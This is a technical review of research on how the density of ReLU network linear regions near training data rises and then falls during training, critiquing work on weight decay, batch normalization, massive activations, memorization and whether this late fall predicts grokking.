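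The effect of more data is larger when training is measured in epochs instead of steps. At a batch size of 200, one epoch takes 300 steps with 60,000 images and five steps with 1,000. Step 10,000 is therefore in the 34th epoch on the full dataset and the 2,000th on the smaller one. A late fall in density on the full dataset could occur within a training run of ordinary length.

Humayun and colleagues describe the effect of weight decay in three different ways. In their summary table, raising weight decay from 0 to 1 delays the change. In the main text, they call the effect non-monotonic, because different amounts of weight decay either delay or hasten region migration. In the appendix, they write that more weight decay delays or removes the late fall around training images. They also describe the experiment as a CNN on CIFAR-10 in the text, but as an MLP on MNIST in the caption of the figure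 cited there.

Patel and Montúfar trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on a subset of MNIST, using Adam and different amounts of weight decay. With more weight decay, the late fall in region density came earlier and the final density was lower. Across these runs, a linear fit on a quantity they derive from the weight decay accounts for about 70% of the variation in final density.

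The choice of measure could explain part of the disagreement. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which can lower the expected boundary density even if every boundary stays where it is, while the boundary-crossing count would not change. The networks and the range of weight decay also differ, and a weight decay of 1 is extreme. Settling the question would require computing both measures on the same networks and recording the weight norms.

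The evidence doesn't yet support a general rule for weight decay, but its reported effects do influence how researchers design these experiments. Fahradyan and colleagues relied on the finding that weight decay postpones the late fall in density, so they set weight decay to zero for every network they trained except the MLP.

It is also unclear how much these results depend on the optimizer. Humayun and colleagues note that all their evidence for region migration comes from Adam, and Fahradyan and colleagues also used Adam for the networks they trained. Zhu and colleagues used SGD but stopped training long before a late fall in density could be expected. The effect of replacing ReLU with GELU has been tested, and it made little difference in MLPs with three, four and five layers of width 200 on MNIST.

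### Batch normalization

Batch normalization shifts and rescales each neuron's pre-activation using statistics from the current batch of training examples. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the input to a layer and $\mathbf{w}$ a neuron's weights. If $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$ over the batch, the normalized pre-activation is

$$z = \gamma\,\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v} - m}{\tau} + \beta ,$$

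where the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. After training, fixed averages over the training data replace the batch statistics.

Suppose first that $\beta = 0$. The neuron's boundary is then the hyperplane $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v} = m$, which passes through the mean of the batch. A point's distance from it is $|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v} - m|\,/\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$, so the average squared distance over the batch is $\tau^2/\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$. If the hyperplane were at some other level, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v} = c$, the average would be

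$$\frac{\tau^2 + (m-c)^2}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}.$$

The average squared distance from the data to the boundary is smallest when $c = m$. For a given weight vector, batch normalization therefore puts the boundary as close to the data as possible by this measure. Humayun and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Balestriero and Baraniuk.

For example, if a weight vector has length 1 and $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ is 2, 3, 5 and 6 at four data points, a boundary at 0 has an average squared distance of 18.5 from the points. Batch normalization moves the boundary to the mean, 4, which reduces the average to 2.5 and puts two points on each side instead of all four on one side. A boundary through the mean always has data on both sides unless all the points lie on it, so no neuron can move its boundary out of the data as long as $\beta$ stays at zero.

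Even so, the boundary need not pass close to any point. In the example, the nearest points are at a distance of 1, so a count of boundary crossings within a radius of 0.005 would not include this neuron at any of them. The boundary could lie in a gap between two classes, which is where region migration is supposed to put it.

The learned shift weakens the effect further. With a nonzero $\beta$, the boundary moves to $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v} = m - \beta\tau/\gamma$, and the average squared distance grows to

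$$\frac{\tau^2}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\left(1 + \frac{\beta^2}{\gamma^2}\right).$$

A network can thus learn to move its boundaries away from the data despite batch normalization, by making $\beta$ large compared with $\gamma$. The distances in these formulas are measured in the layer's own input space, so for later layers they don't directly give distances from the original images.

The experiments are consistent with batch normalization pulling linear regions strongly toward the data and the network partly overcoming that pull. When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalization after every convolution in their CIFAR-10 network, the region count around the data was higher overall and rose from the start instead of falling first. It fell later, but stayed higher than in the network without batch normalization. They did not see delayed robustness in this run.

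In a ResNet18 trained with batch normalization on the full ImageNet dataset, the count around 1,000 test images rose throughout training, with no sign of region migration. There is no matching run without batch normalization, so it is unclear how much of this result comes from batch normalization and how much from the size of the task. The training may also have been too short for a late fall to appear.

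Normalization alone does not prevent the late fall in region density. Fahradyan and colleagues still observed it in transformers with layer normalization. Layer normalization rescales the entries of one input's representation relative to each other. It does not average over different inputs, so it does not place each neuron's boundary at the centre of the data.

Given these results, the "always" in the title *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* is too strong. The standard ResNet18 includes batch normalization, but Humayun and colleagues left it out of all their main runs. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that networks without batch normalization often show a late fall in region density when trained for long enough with Adam.

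They also make a narrower claim, that a rise in the region count followed by a late fall always leads to delayed generalization or delayed robustness. The CIFAR-10 network with batch normalization may be a counterexample even to this claim, because its count rose and then fell without a gain in robustness. Their summary of the experiments lists the outcome as "Does not occur/significantly delayed", so robustness might still have improved in a longer run.

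## Proposed causes of the late fall in density

A training loss depends on a network's outputs, not on where its neuron boundaries lie, so it isn't obvious why the boundaries move away from the data points once the network fits them. Humayun and colleagues attribute the movement to the dynamics of training but don't identify a mechanism. Patel and Montúfar link the late fall to smaller weights and simpler features. In *GrokAlign* (2025), Walker, Humayun and colleagues point to gradients that line up with the data. Fahradyan and colleagues point to a few very large entries in the network's hidden representations.

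### Features of low rank

Inside a linear region, a layer's pre-activations are an affine function of the network's input, and the matrix of that function is the layer's Jacobian. Each row is the gradient of one neuron's pre-activation. If the Jacobian of a layer with 200 neurons has rank 3 at an MNIST image, one can alter the image slightly in 781 independent directions without changing any of the 200 pre-activations.

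Patel and Montúfar average this rank over the data and the bias noise to get the local rank. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches its input along certain perpendicular directions. In calculations, Patel and Montúfar count only singular values of at least some small ε.

Their Theorem 5 connects the local rank to the expected boundary density, which adds up each neuron's gradient norm times the density of the bias noise at its pre-activation. The noise density never exceeds $0.4/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, so the total is at most $0.4/\sigma$ times the sum of the average gradient norms. Within one layer, the squared gradient norms add up to the sum of the Jacobian's squared singular values. Let $r_\ell$ be the local rank of layer $\ell$, $n_\ell$ its width, and $G$ an upper limit on the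 singular values of every layer's Jacobian. Singular values that count towards the rank contribute at most $G^2$ each, and the others at most $\epsilon^2$ each. For a network with $d$ inputs and expected boundary density $\bar f$, the theorem states

$$\bar f \;\le\; \frac{0.4\,d}{\sigma}\sum_{\ell}\sqrt{G^2 r_\ell + \epsilon^2 n_\ell}\,.$$

The factor $d$ comes from an error in the proof, which treats a matrix norm equal to the largest row sum as if it added up all the rows. The correct step multiplies each term of the sum by $\sqrt{n_\ell}$ rather than $d$. For a network of width 200 on MNIST, the correction tightens the bound, since $\sqrt{200}$ is about 14 and $d$ is 784. For a very wide layer with few inputs, the printed bound can fail.

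Conversely, apart from some correction terms, the local ranks of all layers add up to at most a constant times the density divided by $\epsilon^2$. A network with very low density near the data must therefore also have low-rank features there.

Low rank alone does not make the density low, however. For example, four first-layer neurons with two inputs and no biases have a weight matrix of rank 2 if two of them have weights (1, 0) and two have weights (0, 1), but rank 1 if all four have weights (1, 0). In both cases, every neuron has a gradient of length 1 and a pre-activation of zero at the origin, so the density there is $1.6/\sigma$. The theorem's bound is also the same, because the largest singular value rises from $\sqrt{2}$ to 2 as the rank falls. A fall in rank lowers the bound only if the remaining directions do not become steep enough to offset it.

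The threshold ε also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If all the gradients in a layer shrink, more singular values drop below ε, so the measured rank falls together with the density. The close correlation between the two in Patel and Montúfar's regression task may arise partly because both depend on steepness. On MNIST, the local rank and density of a network with three hidden layers of 200 neurons dropped at roughly the same time late in training, but Patel and Montúfar describe the rank's behaviour there as much more complex.

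### Smaller weights

The gradient of a neuron in layer $\ell$ is a product of $\ell$ weight matrices, with the zeros and ones of the activation pattern in between. Halving every weight in the network therefore divides the gradient by $2^\ell$. Patel and Montúfar use this to bound the density by the size of the weights. Their Proposition 8 has the form

$$\bar f \;\le\; K\,R^{L},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $K$ depends on the noise level and the network's dimensions. $R$ is the representation cost of the network's function, meaning the smallest parameter norm with which a network of this architecture could compute it. The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of all squared parameters.

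Using $R$ is a mistake, because rescaling a neuron can raise the density without changing the function, and so without changing $R$. The calculation instead supports a bound in terms of the network's actual parameter norm, with the power $L$ applying when the deepest layers dominate. This bound is enough for the rest of the argument.

Corollary 10 relates the bound on the density to the weight decay $\lambda$. If the parameter norm late in training is proportional to the $L$-th root of $\log(1/\lambda)$, the bound is proportional to $\log(1/\lambda)$. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.01 would then halve the bound. This prediction fits Patel and Montúfar's experiments with one hidden layer, in which stronger weight decay made the density fall earlier and reach a lower final value.

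But the corollary can't explain a late fall without weight decay, because $\log(1/\lambda)$ grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. Humayun and colleagues found the late fall mostly in networks without weight decay, and Fahradyan and colleagues also trained most of their networks without it. Something else would have to keep the weights small in these runs. The bound also doesn't cover the boundary-crossing count, which both groups used.

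### From the kernel regime to the rich regime

Patel and Montúfar explain the late fall with an account of grokking that Lyu and co-workers published in 2024. Training starts in the kernel regime, where the parameters barely move from their initial values. The network can still fit its training data, because many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Patel and Montúfar prove that in a network with one hidden layer, a small change in the parameters changes the density by at most a constant times the size of that change.

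Weight decay eventually takes the network into the rich regime, in which its neurons learn features specific to the data. Lyu and co-workers show for smooth networks with two classes that the parameters then approach, in direction, a candidate solution of

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(\mathbf{x}_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i .$$

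Here $N_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, and the label $y_i$ is 1 or −1. The problem is to find the smallest weights that classify every training example correctly with a margin of at least 1.

Timor and co-workers had already studied the exact solution of this problem. They bound the ratio between a weight matrix's Frobenius norm, which combines all its singular values, and its operator norm, which is the largest singular value. A ratio near 1 means a single direction dominates the matrix. Patel and Montúfar use this result to bound the density in their Proposition 9.

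The bound on the ratio is informative mainly for deep networks. If a three-layer network whose weight matrices have Frobenius norms of at most 10 can solve the task, the bound limits the harmonic mean of the ratios to about 1.7 for a 30-layer network, but only to about 6.9 for a four-layer network. A random 200 × 200 matrix has a ratio of about 7, so the bound would rule out almost nothing for the four-layer networks in most of the MNIST experiments.

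Patel and Montúfar acknowledge several gaps:

- Proposition 9 assumes that training finds the global optimum, whereas the theory of the rich regime only guarantees a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for one.
- That theory requires a smooth network, and a ReLU network has corners at its neuron boundaries. They suggest that more general notions of a derivative might close this gap.
- The bounds make no use of the data distribution, so they are probably much looser than necessary.
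- They do not analyse how the density changes from step to step, which they leave as an open problem.

The regimes also don't account for the rise in density before the late fall. If the parameters barely move early in training, the density should be nearly constant until the rich regime begins and then drop.

Some direct evidence suggests that the weights reorganize. Patel and Montúfar trained a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images and plotted its weight vectors in two dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep similar vectors close together. After a million steps, well after the drop in density, the vectors formed more intricate clusters than at step 494. This suggests that feature learning accompanies the drop, but comparing two steps can't show which change came first.

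### Gradients that align with the data

Walker and colleagues study the Jacobian of the whole network, whose rows are the gradients of its outputs. They call the network aligned at an input $\mathbf{x}$ if every row is a multiple of $\mathbf{x}$. Their Theorem 2 states that a piecewise affine network is aligned at its training points if it minimizes squared error or cross-entropy subject to the constraints that the Jacobian's norm stays below a limit and that the constant term of the affine function is zero at each training point.

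Without a constant term, each output is the dot product of a row of the Jacobian with $\mathbf{x}$. Any part of the row perpendicular to $\mathbf{x}$ adds nothing to this product but uses up some of the permitted norm, so in an optimal network each row is parallel to $\mathbf{x}$.

The evidence linking alignment to region migration is a pair of SplineCam drawings of an MNIST network, one from when it had memorized its training data and one from when it generalized. The theorem doesn't establish this link, because it concerns the slope at a data point, not the distance from that point to the edge of its region. A network can be perfectly aligned at a point right next to a neuron boundary.

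Alignment also depends on keeping the Jacobian small. In an experiment with MNIST zeros and ones, the gradients grew during ordinary training until further learning no longer improved alignment. Walker and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the Jacobian's norm to the loss, a method they call GrokAlign, and report that it brings on grokking much sooner than weight decay. With either the penalty or weight decay, the Jacobians of their MNIST networks approached rank one. This is consistent with Patel and Montúfar's emphasis on rank, but it doesn't explain the unregularized runs.

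Most of these networks have no biases, which satisfies the condition on the constant term. The lack of biases also forces every neuron boundary through the origin, so scaling an image's brightness by a constant factor never moves it across a boundary. Ordinary networks don't have this restriction. A useful next test would be to compute the boundary-crossing count in a network with biases, with and without the Jacobian penalty. If the late fall and grokking both came earlier with the penalty, that would be much stronger evidence for a link.

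### Massive activations

Massive activations are a few entries of a hidden representation that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. According to Fahradyan and colleagues, Sun and co-workers found in 2024 that large language models typically have fewer than ten. These activations appear in early layers, stay roughly the same size through the middle of the network and shrink near the output. Setting them to zero badly damages the model, but replacing them with their average over many inputs makes almost no difference, so they act much like fixed biases.

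Fahradyan and colleagues also found massive activations outside language models. The largest reach about 15,000 in a ResNet18, 2,000 in a small vision transformer and 6,000 in a GPT trained on Shakespeare. They call these activations "the mechanistic cause for region migration".

The argument for one layer starts from the distance between a point and a neuron's boundary, $|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b|\,/\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the layer's input and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the neuron's weights and bias.

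Suppose entry $k$ of $\mathbf{x}$ is massive, and write $\mathbf{x}_{-k}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{-k}$ for the two vectors with entry $k$ set to zero. The dot product is then $w_k x_k + \mathbf{w}_{-k}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{-k}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at most $\lVert\mathbf{w}_{-k}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}_{-k}\rVert$ in absolute value. If the other entries are small enough that $\lVert\mathbf{x}_{-k}\rVert < \eta|x_k|$ for some $\eta$ between 0 and 1, the distance is at least

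$$\frac{|x_k|\,\big(|w_k|-\eta\lVert\mathbf{w}_{-k}\rVert\big)-|b|}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}.$$

As long as $|w_k| > \eta\lVert\mathbf{w}_{-k}\rVert$, this lower limit grows with $|x_k|$. It exceeds a chosen distance $\delta$ for every neuron in the layer when

$$|x_k| > \max_i \frac{\delta\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert+|b_i|}{|w_{i,k}|-\eta\lVert\mathbf{w}_{i,-k}\rVert},$$

which is Proposition 3.1.

For example, the representation (0, 3, 4) lies on the boundary of a neuron with weights (0.5, 1, −1) and bias 1. Changing the representation's first entry to 100 moves it about 33 away from the boundary. With η = 0.06, the proposition guarantees a distance of at least 27.

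The condition on the weights is demanding because every neuron must satisfy it. In a layer with 200 inputs and random Gaussian weights, $\lVert\mathbf{w}_{-k}\rVert$ is about 14 times the typical size of a single weight. Roughly half of the neurons would fail the condition at η = 0.05, and about 1% would still fail at η = 0.001. Training may increase the weights on the massive entry relative to the others, but the experiments track the activations and the count, not these weights.

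In the MLP on MNIST, the massive entries sit in the same positions for images of the same class and in different positions for different classes. Fahradyan and colleagues infer that the network sends each class into its own boundary-free part of the space and leaves the boundaries in between. A massive entry with the same value for every input could not explain why boundaries gather between classes, because it would push all inputs the same way.

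### From one layer to the whole network

A boundary far from a representation inside the network need not be far from the original input, because the earlier layers could stretch a tiny change in the input into a large one. Theorem 3.2 deals with this by following a ball of radius $\delta$ through a network with shortcut connections, in which each layer computes

$$\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{(\ell)\top}\mathbf{x}^{(\ell-1)}+\mathbf{b}^{(\ell)}\big)+\mathbf{x}^{(\ell-1)} .$$

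If $\alpha$ is the largest operator norm of any weight matrix, each layer enlarges the ball by a factor of at most $1+\alpha$. The shortcut copies the massive entry into the next layer, and ReLU can only add to it, so a positive massive entry never shrinks. No neuron boundary crosses the ball in any layer if the conditions of Proposition 3.1 hold throughout and

$$x_k^{(0)} > \max_{\ell,i}\frac{(1+\alpha)^{\ell-1}\,\delta\,\lVert\mathbf{w}^{(\ell)}_i\rVert+|b^{(\ell)}_i|}{|w^{(\ell)}_{i,k}|-\eta\lVert\mathbf{w}^{(\ell)}_{i,-k}\rVert}.$$

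The entire ball then lies in one linear region, and the boundary-crossing count inside it is zero. Trained networks do not reach this extreme.

The factor $(1+\alpha)^{\ell-1}$ makes the requirement grow exponentially with depth. With α = 2, the factor is 27 at the fourth layer and 177,147 at the twelfth. The theorem also requires the massive entry to be present in the input. No pixel in an image is far larger than all the others, so the theorem applies only from the layer where the massive activation emerges, and the ball's radius is measured in that layer's representation rather than in the original image.

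Fahradyan and colleagues note that the theory leaves out attention and normalization, which transformers rely on. Normalization changes the argument considerably, because a larger massive activation can't keep moving the normalized representation further from the boundaries. Suppose a representation has 768 entries, one equal to 6,000 and the rest around 1 in size. Layer normalization divides every entry by the standard deviation, about 216, so the massive entry becomes about 28. An entry of 60,000 would also become about 28.

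In the example, normalization makes small differences in the other entries about 216 times smaller before they reach the next neurons, so a small neighbourhood is less likely to straddle a boundary. This fits an observation in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a study of the Llama and Qwen language models, that normalization turns representations with massive activations into sparse, nearly constant vectors. Massive activations could therefore lower the count in transformers too, but by shrinking the neighbourhood rather than by moving it away from the boundaries, as in the theorem.

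### Removing the large entries

To test for a causal link, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations of trained networks to zero and compared the result with that of zeroing the same number chosen at random. They attacked the inputs and recorded consistency, the share of predictions, correct or not, that the attack left unchanged.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Boundary-crossing count |
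|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88 | 39.84 | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny | Top 4 | 59.38 | 21.88 | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | Random 4 | 71.72 | 38.75 | 47.20 |
| GPT | None | 63.48 | 59.38 | 11.65 |
| GPT | Top 4 | 25.98 | 1.95 | 43.09 |
| GPT | Random 4 | 63.67 | 57.30 | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21 | 6.64 | 2,483.28 |
| Pythia 160M | Top 6 | 21.09 | 0.98 | 3,255.83 |
| Pythia 160M | Random 6 | 40.55 | 6.05 | 2,517.70 |

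Removing the largest activations nearly quadrupled the count in the GPT and raised it by about 30% in the other two networks, while random removals barely changed it. With the weights held fixed, the low counts in these trained networks therefore depend on the largest activations. The uncertainty is larger for ViT Tiny. Its percentages for the intact network and the top-4 removal are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests a sample of only 128 images, with 51 unchanged predictions before the removal and 28 after it.

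The random control is weak because it doesn't match the size of the change. Setting an entry of 6,000 to zero moves the representation thousands of times further than setting a typical entry to zero. Perhaps any move of that length would put the representation outside its usual range, where boundaries are dense. A better control would shift it by the same distance in a random direction.

The GPT also lost more than half of its accuracy, so the removal did more than undo region migration. A damaged network may be less certain of its predictions, which would make them easier for an attack to change. Measuring consistency instead of adversarial accuracy avoids the problem of having few correct predictions, but it does not rule out this effect.

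Sun and co-workers found that replacing each massive activation with its average over many inputs hardly affects accuracy, which suggests a cleaner test. If the count of linear regions stayed low after this replacement, the size of the activations would be enough to explain the low count. Gradually shrinking the activations from there would show whether the count rises before accuracy collapses.

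Fahradyan and colleagues scaled the dominant activation in the input to an MLP's last layer to 66%, 33% and 0% of its value, and drew that layer's regions with SplineCam. The MLP had shortcut connections and was four layers deep and 200 neurons wide. The further they reduced the activation, the more densely the region boundaries surrounded the data points. In one example, removing it completely raised the number of regions in the plotted slice from 3,083 to 4,558.

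That graded response is more informative than the two region counts. Changing the layer's input moves the representations but not the layer's hyperplanes. A slice through the representations therefore probably lies in a different plane after the removal, and slices of one network can differ severalfold in their number of regions. The drawings support the claim that the large entry keeps the representations away from crowded areas, but they don't show boundaries moving back towards the data.

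None of these interventions shows that the growth of massive activations caused the fall in density during training. Testing this would require capping the largest activations from some point before the late fall and continuing to train. If the density still fell at the same time, massive activations would not be necessary for the fall. Even if the cap prevented or delayed the fall, the explanation would be incomplete, since Fahradyan and colleagues say they do not know why massive activations emerge, or why networks develop a few huge entries instead of many moderately large ones.

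### Networks without shortcut connections

Fahradyan and colleagues also trained an MLP on MNIST with eight layers of width 200 and no shortcut connections. Massive activations emerged in the first layer but gradually faded in the later layers. They conclude that shortcut connections are the main reason these activations persist.

This limits the explanation's scope, because Humayun and colleagues found the late fall in MLPs and convolutional networks without shortcuts. Persistent massive activations therefore can't be necessary for the fall in every architecture. Large activations in the early layers might still contribute, or the density might fall for a different reason in these networks, such as smaller gradients. Comparing the count layer by layer with and without shortcuts would help test the explanation. If it is right, the density should fall less in layers where the large activations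 have faded.

### During language-model pretraining

Fahradyan and colleagues used Pythia's public checkpoints to compare the largest activations with the boundary-crossing count during pretraining. At each checkpoint, they added up the three largest activations in each token's representation and averaged the sums over tokens and samples. They also computed the boundary-crossing count and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly when AutoAttack altered its token embeddings.

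In Pythia 1.4B, the largest activations grew while the region count fell and accuracy under attack increased. The other model sizes showed the same trend. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano (2025) independently found that massive activations across the Pythia family develop during training along a regular curve, which a five-parameter formula describes well.

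The matching curves are weaker evidence than the removals because many quantities rise or fall steadily during pretraining and would correlate with the count. Comparing the timing across layers could provide a stronger test. If massive activations cause the fall, the count in each layer should drop when large entries begin to dominate that layer's input.

Model families differ in which tokens carry massive activations, which offers another way to test whether these activations explain the fall. Every token has them in GPT and Pythia, and Fahradyan and colleagues found the same in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. In the small vision transformer, only the classification token has them. This is an extra token whose final representation the classifier uses. Fahradyan and colleagues argue that each architecture has massive activations where it makes predictions. However, Sun and colleagues report that not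 every token in LLaMA 2 has them. If the number of linear regions also fell around LLaMA 2 tokens without massive activations, something else would have to explain the fall around those tokens.

Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that the density falls early in Pythia because of the size of the training data, but the size of the models could explain it equally well. The suggestion is based on MNIST experiments that used at most 60,000 images. Greater width and depth also brought the fall forward in those experiments, and Pythia's models are much larger than the MNIST networks. The Pythia models differ in size but train on the same text, so comparing them can help separate the two explanations. If the fall came at about the same step in all of them, dataset size would be the more likely reason.

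## Memorization and late generalization

To memorize random labels, a network has to give similar inputs unrelated outputs, so its function must bend often near the training data. A rule that generalizes usually needs fewer bends. A high density of neuron boundaries near training points might therefore indicate memorization, and a fall in density might indicate that the network is about to generalize.

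### Random labels

When Humayun and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with random labels, having more to memorize made the boundary-crossing count rise for longer and delayed its later fall. The delay appeared around both training and test images, but the count around random points changed much less.

Training accuracy might show the same thing, though, because the rise generally lasts until the network fits its training data, and random labels take longer to fit. To find out whether the count adds any information, one could compare two networks with the same training loss, one trained on correct labels and the other on random ones.

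The number of linear regions near the data eventually falls with random labels too. Random labels leave no rule to learn, so the network can't be generalizing. A late fall may therefore mean only that the region boundaries have moved away from the memorized points, and it isn't evidence that the network has stopped memorizing.

Hanin and Rolnick found nearly constant region counts under label noise, but this doesn't rule out a local effect. They counted regions along lines through the origin and a randomly chosen MNIST image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an image is typically about 9 units from the origin, and a neighbourhood of radius 0.005 around it covers only 0.01 units of the line. Region boundaries could therefore move closer to the image without changing the total count.

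In their experiments with random points in the plane, the number of regions increased with the amount to memorize, except at the largest amount, where the network essentially failed to learn the labels. A low count can therefore mean that a network has found a simple rule or that it has learned almost nothing. Even among networks with the same accuracy, those with larger initial weights had more regions.

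Novak and colleagues compared pairs of fully connected networks that differed only in whether their training labels were correct or random. They kept only pairs in which both networks fitted all the CIFAR-10 training images. Random labels raised the number of sign changes on paths around test images. This is better evidence that region density reflects memorization, because training accuracy was the same for both networks. The effect may not hold for other architectures, since *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* found it in a ResNet but hardly ever in VGG8.

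### Gradient norms as a predictor of generalization

Novak and colleagues also measured the Jacobian norm, the overall size of the gradients of the class probabilities with respect to the input. In further matched comparisons, they trained networks with and without data augmentation, with ReLU or a saturating activation function, and with small batches or the full training set at each step. The variant that generalized better had the smaller Jacobian norm in every comparison. It also had fewer sign changes, except in the comparison of batch sizes.

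The two measures differ more when networks vary in many settings at once, and the Jacobian norm is then clearly the better predictor of the gap between training and test performance. It correlated with this gap on every image dataset tested, while the number of sign changes generally did not, either for the CIFAR-10 networks mentioned earlier or for 2,097 networks that fitted at least 99.9% of the CIFAR-100 training set.

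Some of its advantage may come from the network's confidence and not from the geometry of its regions. With two classes, let $p$ be the predicted probability of the correct class and $u$ the difference between the two raw outputs. Then

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla u .$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Two networks with identical neuron boundaries can therefore have very different Jacobian norms. Novak and colleagues found that the gradients of the raw outputs, which lack this factor, were less predictive.

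The formula also explains why the Jacobian norm at an individual image is a weak indicator of whether the image is classified correctly. The factor is just as small when $p$ is 0.01, so a confident mistake can have as small a norm as a confident correct answer. In the experiments, the test images with the largest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

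### The gap between training and test points

In the MNIST MLPs, the boundary-crossing count around training images differs clearly from the count around test images during the rise and the late fall. Humayun and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks are vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular example was in the training set. Such an attack could reveal that a hospital used someone's record to train a model.

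They expect the vulnerability to be greatest late in training, and they cite earlier work by Tan and co-workers that used early stopping as a defence. This is a conjecture. They did not run a membership inference attack, so their experiments don't show how much an attacker could learn from the count.

Even when the average counts for training and test images clearly differ, the count around a single image can be almost useless for telling whether that image was in the training set. Suppose the counts have a standard deviation of 10 and are on average 2 higher around training images. Humayun and colleagues average over 1,000 training and 10,000 test images, so the difference would have a standard error of about 0.33 and would be clear on a plot. But if the counts are normally distributed, an attacker using the best threshold would classify only 54% of images correctly, compared with 50% for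 guessing.

The gap can also reverse. The count is higher around training images than around test images while boundaries accumulate, but Humayun and colleagues report that it can become lower when counts fall late in training. An attacker would need to know which phase the network had reached, and the average gap would disappear near the crossover. Adding up the counts across layers may also hide useful information, because the gap is distinct in the early layers and negligible in the deeper ones.

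It may still be possible to tell which images the CIFAR-10 CNNs were trained on, even though these networks show almost no gap. A simple attack is to guess that an image was in the training set whenever the network classifies it correctly. If training accuracy is 100% and test accuracy is 75%, the guess is right for every training image and a quarter of the test images, or 62.5% of the time when there are equal numbers of both. An attack based on density would have to beat this and, unlike the simple attack, needs access to the network's pre-activations.

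It is not clear why the CNNs lack a gap. Their counts include only the convolutional layers and would miss memorization in the fully connected layer before the output. The MLPs also trained on only 1,000 images, which makes memorization easier. Training both architectures on the same number of images would help separate the two explanations.

### Does the late fall predict grokking?

Humayun and colleagues observed grokking, a late rise in ordinary test accuracy, in two settings. The first was an MLP with four layers of width 200, trained on MNIST with its initial parameters multiplied by eight. The second was a transformer trained on part of a modular addition table and tested on the rest. Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, so modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 is 13. In both settings, the number of linear regions near the data fell as the network grokked.

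For the transformer, the measure includes sign changes only in the fully connected layers, since the attention layers have no ReLU or GELU neurons. It could therefore miss changes in the attention layers, which combine information from the two input numbers.

Humayun and colleagues claim that the late fall "always precedes the onset of delayed generalization or delayed robustness". For generalization, the evidence comes from these two settings and from versions of the MNIST network that differ in depth. All the other runs concern delayed robustness. The researchers also don't give a threshold for when the fall or the generalization begins. This makes the claim hard to refute, because someone who has seen the whole curve can usually choose a starting point for the fall that comes before the generalization.

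Predicting grokking during training is harder than recognizing it afterwards. In most runs the count also falls right after initialization, so an alarm triggered by any fall would go off far too early. An alarm that waited for a second fall would never go off for the MNIST network with enlarged initial parameters, because its count doesn't have the early fall. Humayun and colleagues also write that grokking occurs *during* region migration, which might leave little or no warning time.

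A fair test would fix the prediction rule in advance. For example, one could predict generalization when the count has stayed at least 10% below its highest value so far for 1,000 steps, starting only after training accuracy has reached its maximum. The test would then measure how long before generalization the prediction came, and how often it was made in runs that never generalized. The late fall in the random-label runs suggests that such a rule would sometimes give false positives.

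The count is also a poor guide at the start of training, at least when large initial parameters cause the delay. Rescaling a first-layer neuron doesn't move its boundary, so in a network with one hidden layer the initial count is the same at every scale, even though the scale can determine whether the network groks. In deeper networks, rescaling moves the boundaries only by reducing the biases' influence. Multiplying all weights and biases by eight makes a second-layer bias eight times smaller relative to the weighted inputs, and a third-layer bias 64 times smaller.

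The weight norm is eight times as large from the first step, so here it gives an earlier warning than region density. In other cases it can be misleading, because rescaling a neuron's weights can raise the norm without changing the function. For example, this happens when the incoming and outgoing weights change from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1.

### The linear mapping number

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, propose a measure called the linear mapping number, which extends counting linear regions to networks with smooth activation functions. For each pair of inputs $i$ and $j$, they record the network's outputs at 21 points along the straight line between the inputs and fit a line to each output. The linear connectivity $L_{ij}$ is the average $r^2$ of these fits, the share of the variation that the fitted line explains. It is 1 if the outputs change linearly and 0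 if they trace a symmetric parabola.

The values form a matrix with one row and one column per input. Let $\tilde\lambda_i$ be the absolute values of its eigenvalues, divided by their sum. The linear mapping number is

$$2^{S}, \qquad S = -\sum_i \tilde\lambda_i \log_2 \tilde\lambda_i .$$

If the inputs fall into $c$ equally large groups, with perfect connectivity within groups and none between them, the result is exactly $c$.

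For example, suppose a network's single output stays flat for the first half of the path from one input to another, then rises at a constant rate. The straight-line fit has an $r^2$ of about 0.8. The eigenvalues for these two inputs are 1.8 and 0.2. Dividing by 2 gives 0.9 and 0.1, and the linear mapping number is about 1.4. It would be 1 without the bend and 2 if the connectivity were zero.

Unlike the boundary-crossing count, this measure depends on how sharp a bend is relative to the overall change in the output. But it uses straight lines between data points that may be far apart, so it doesn't measure density near any one of them.

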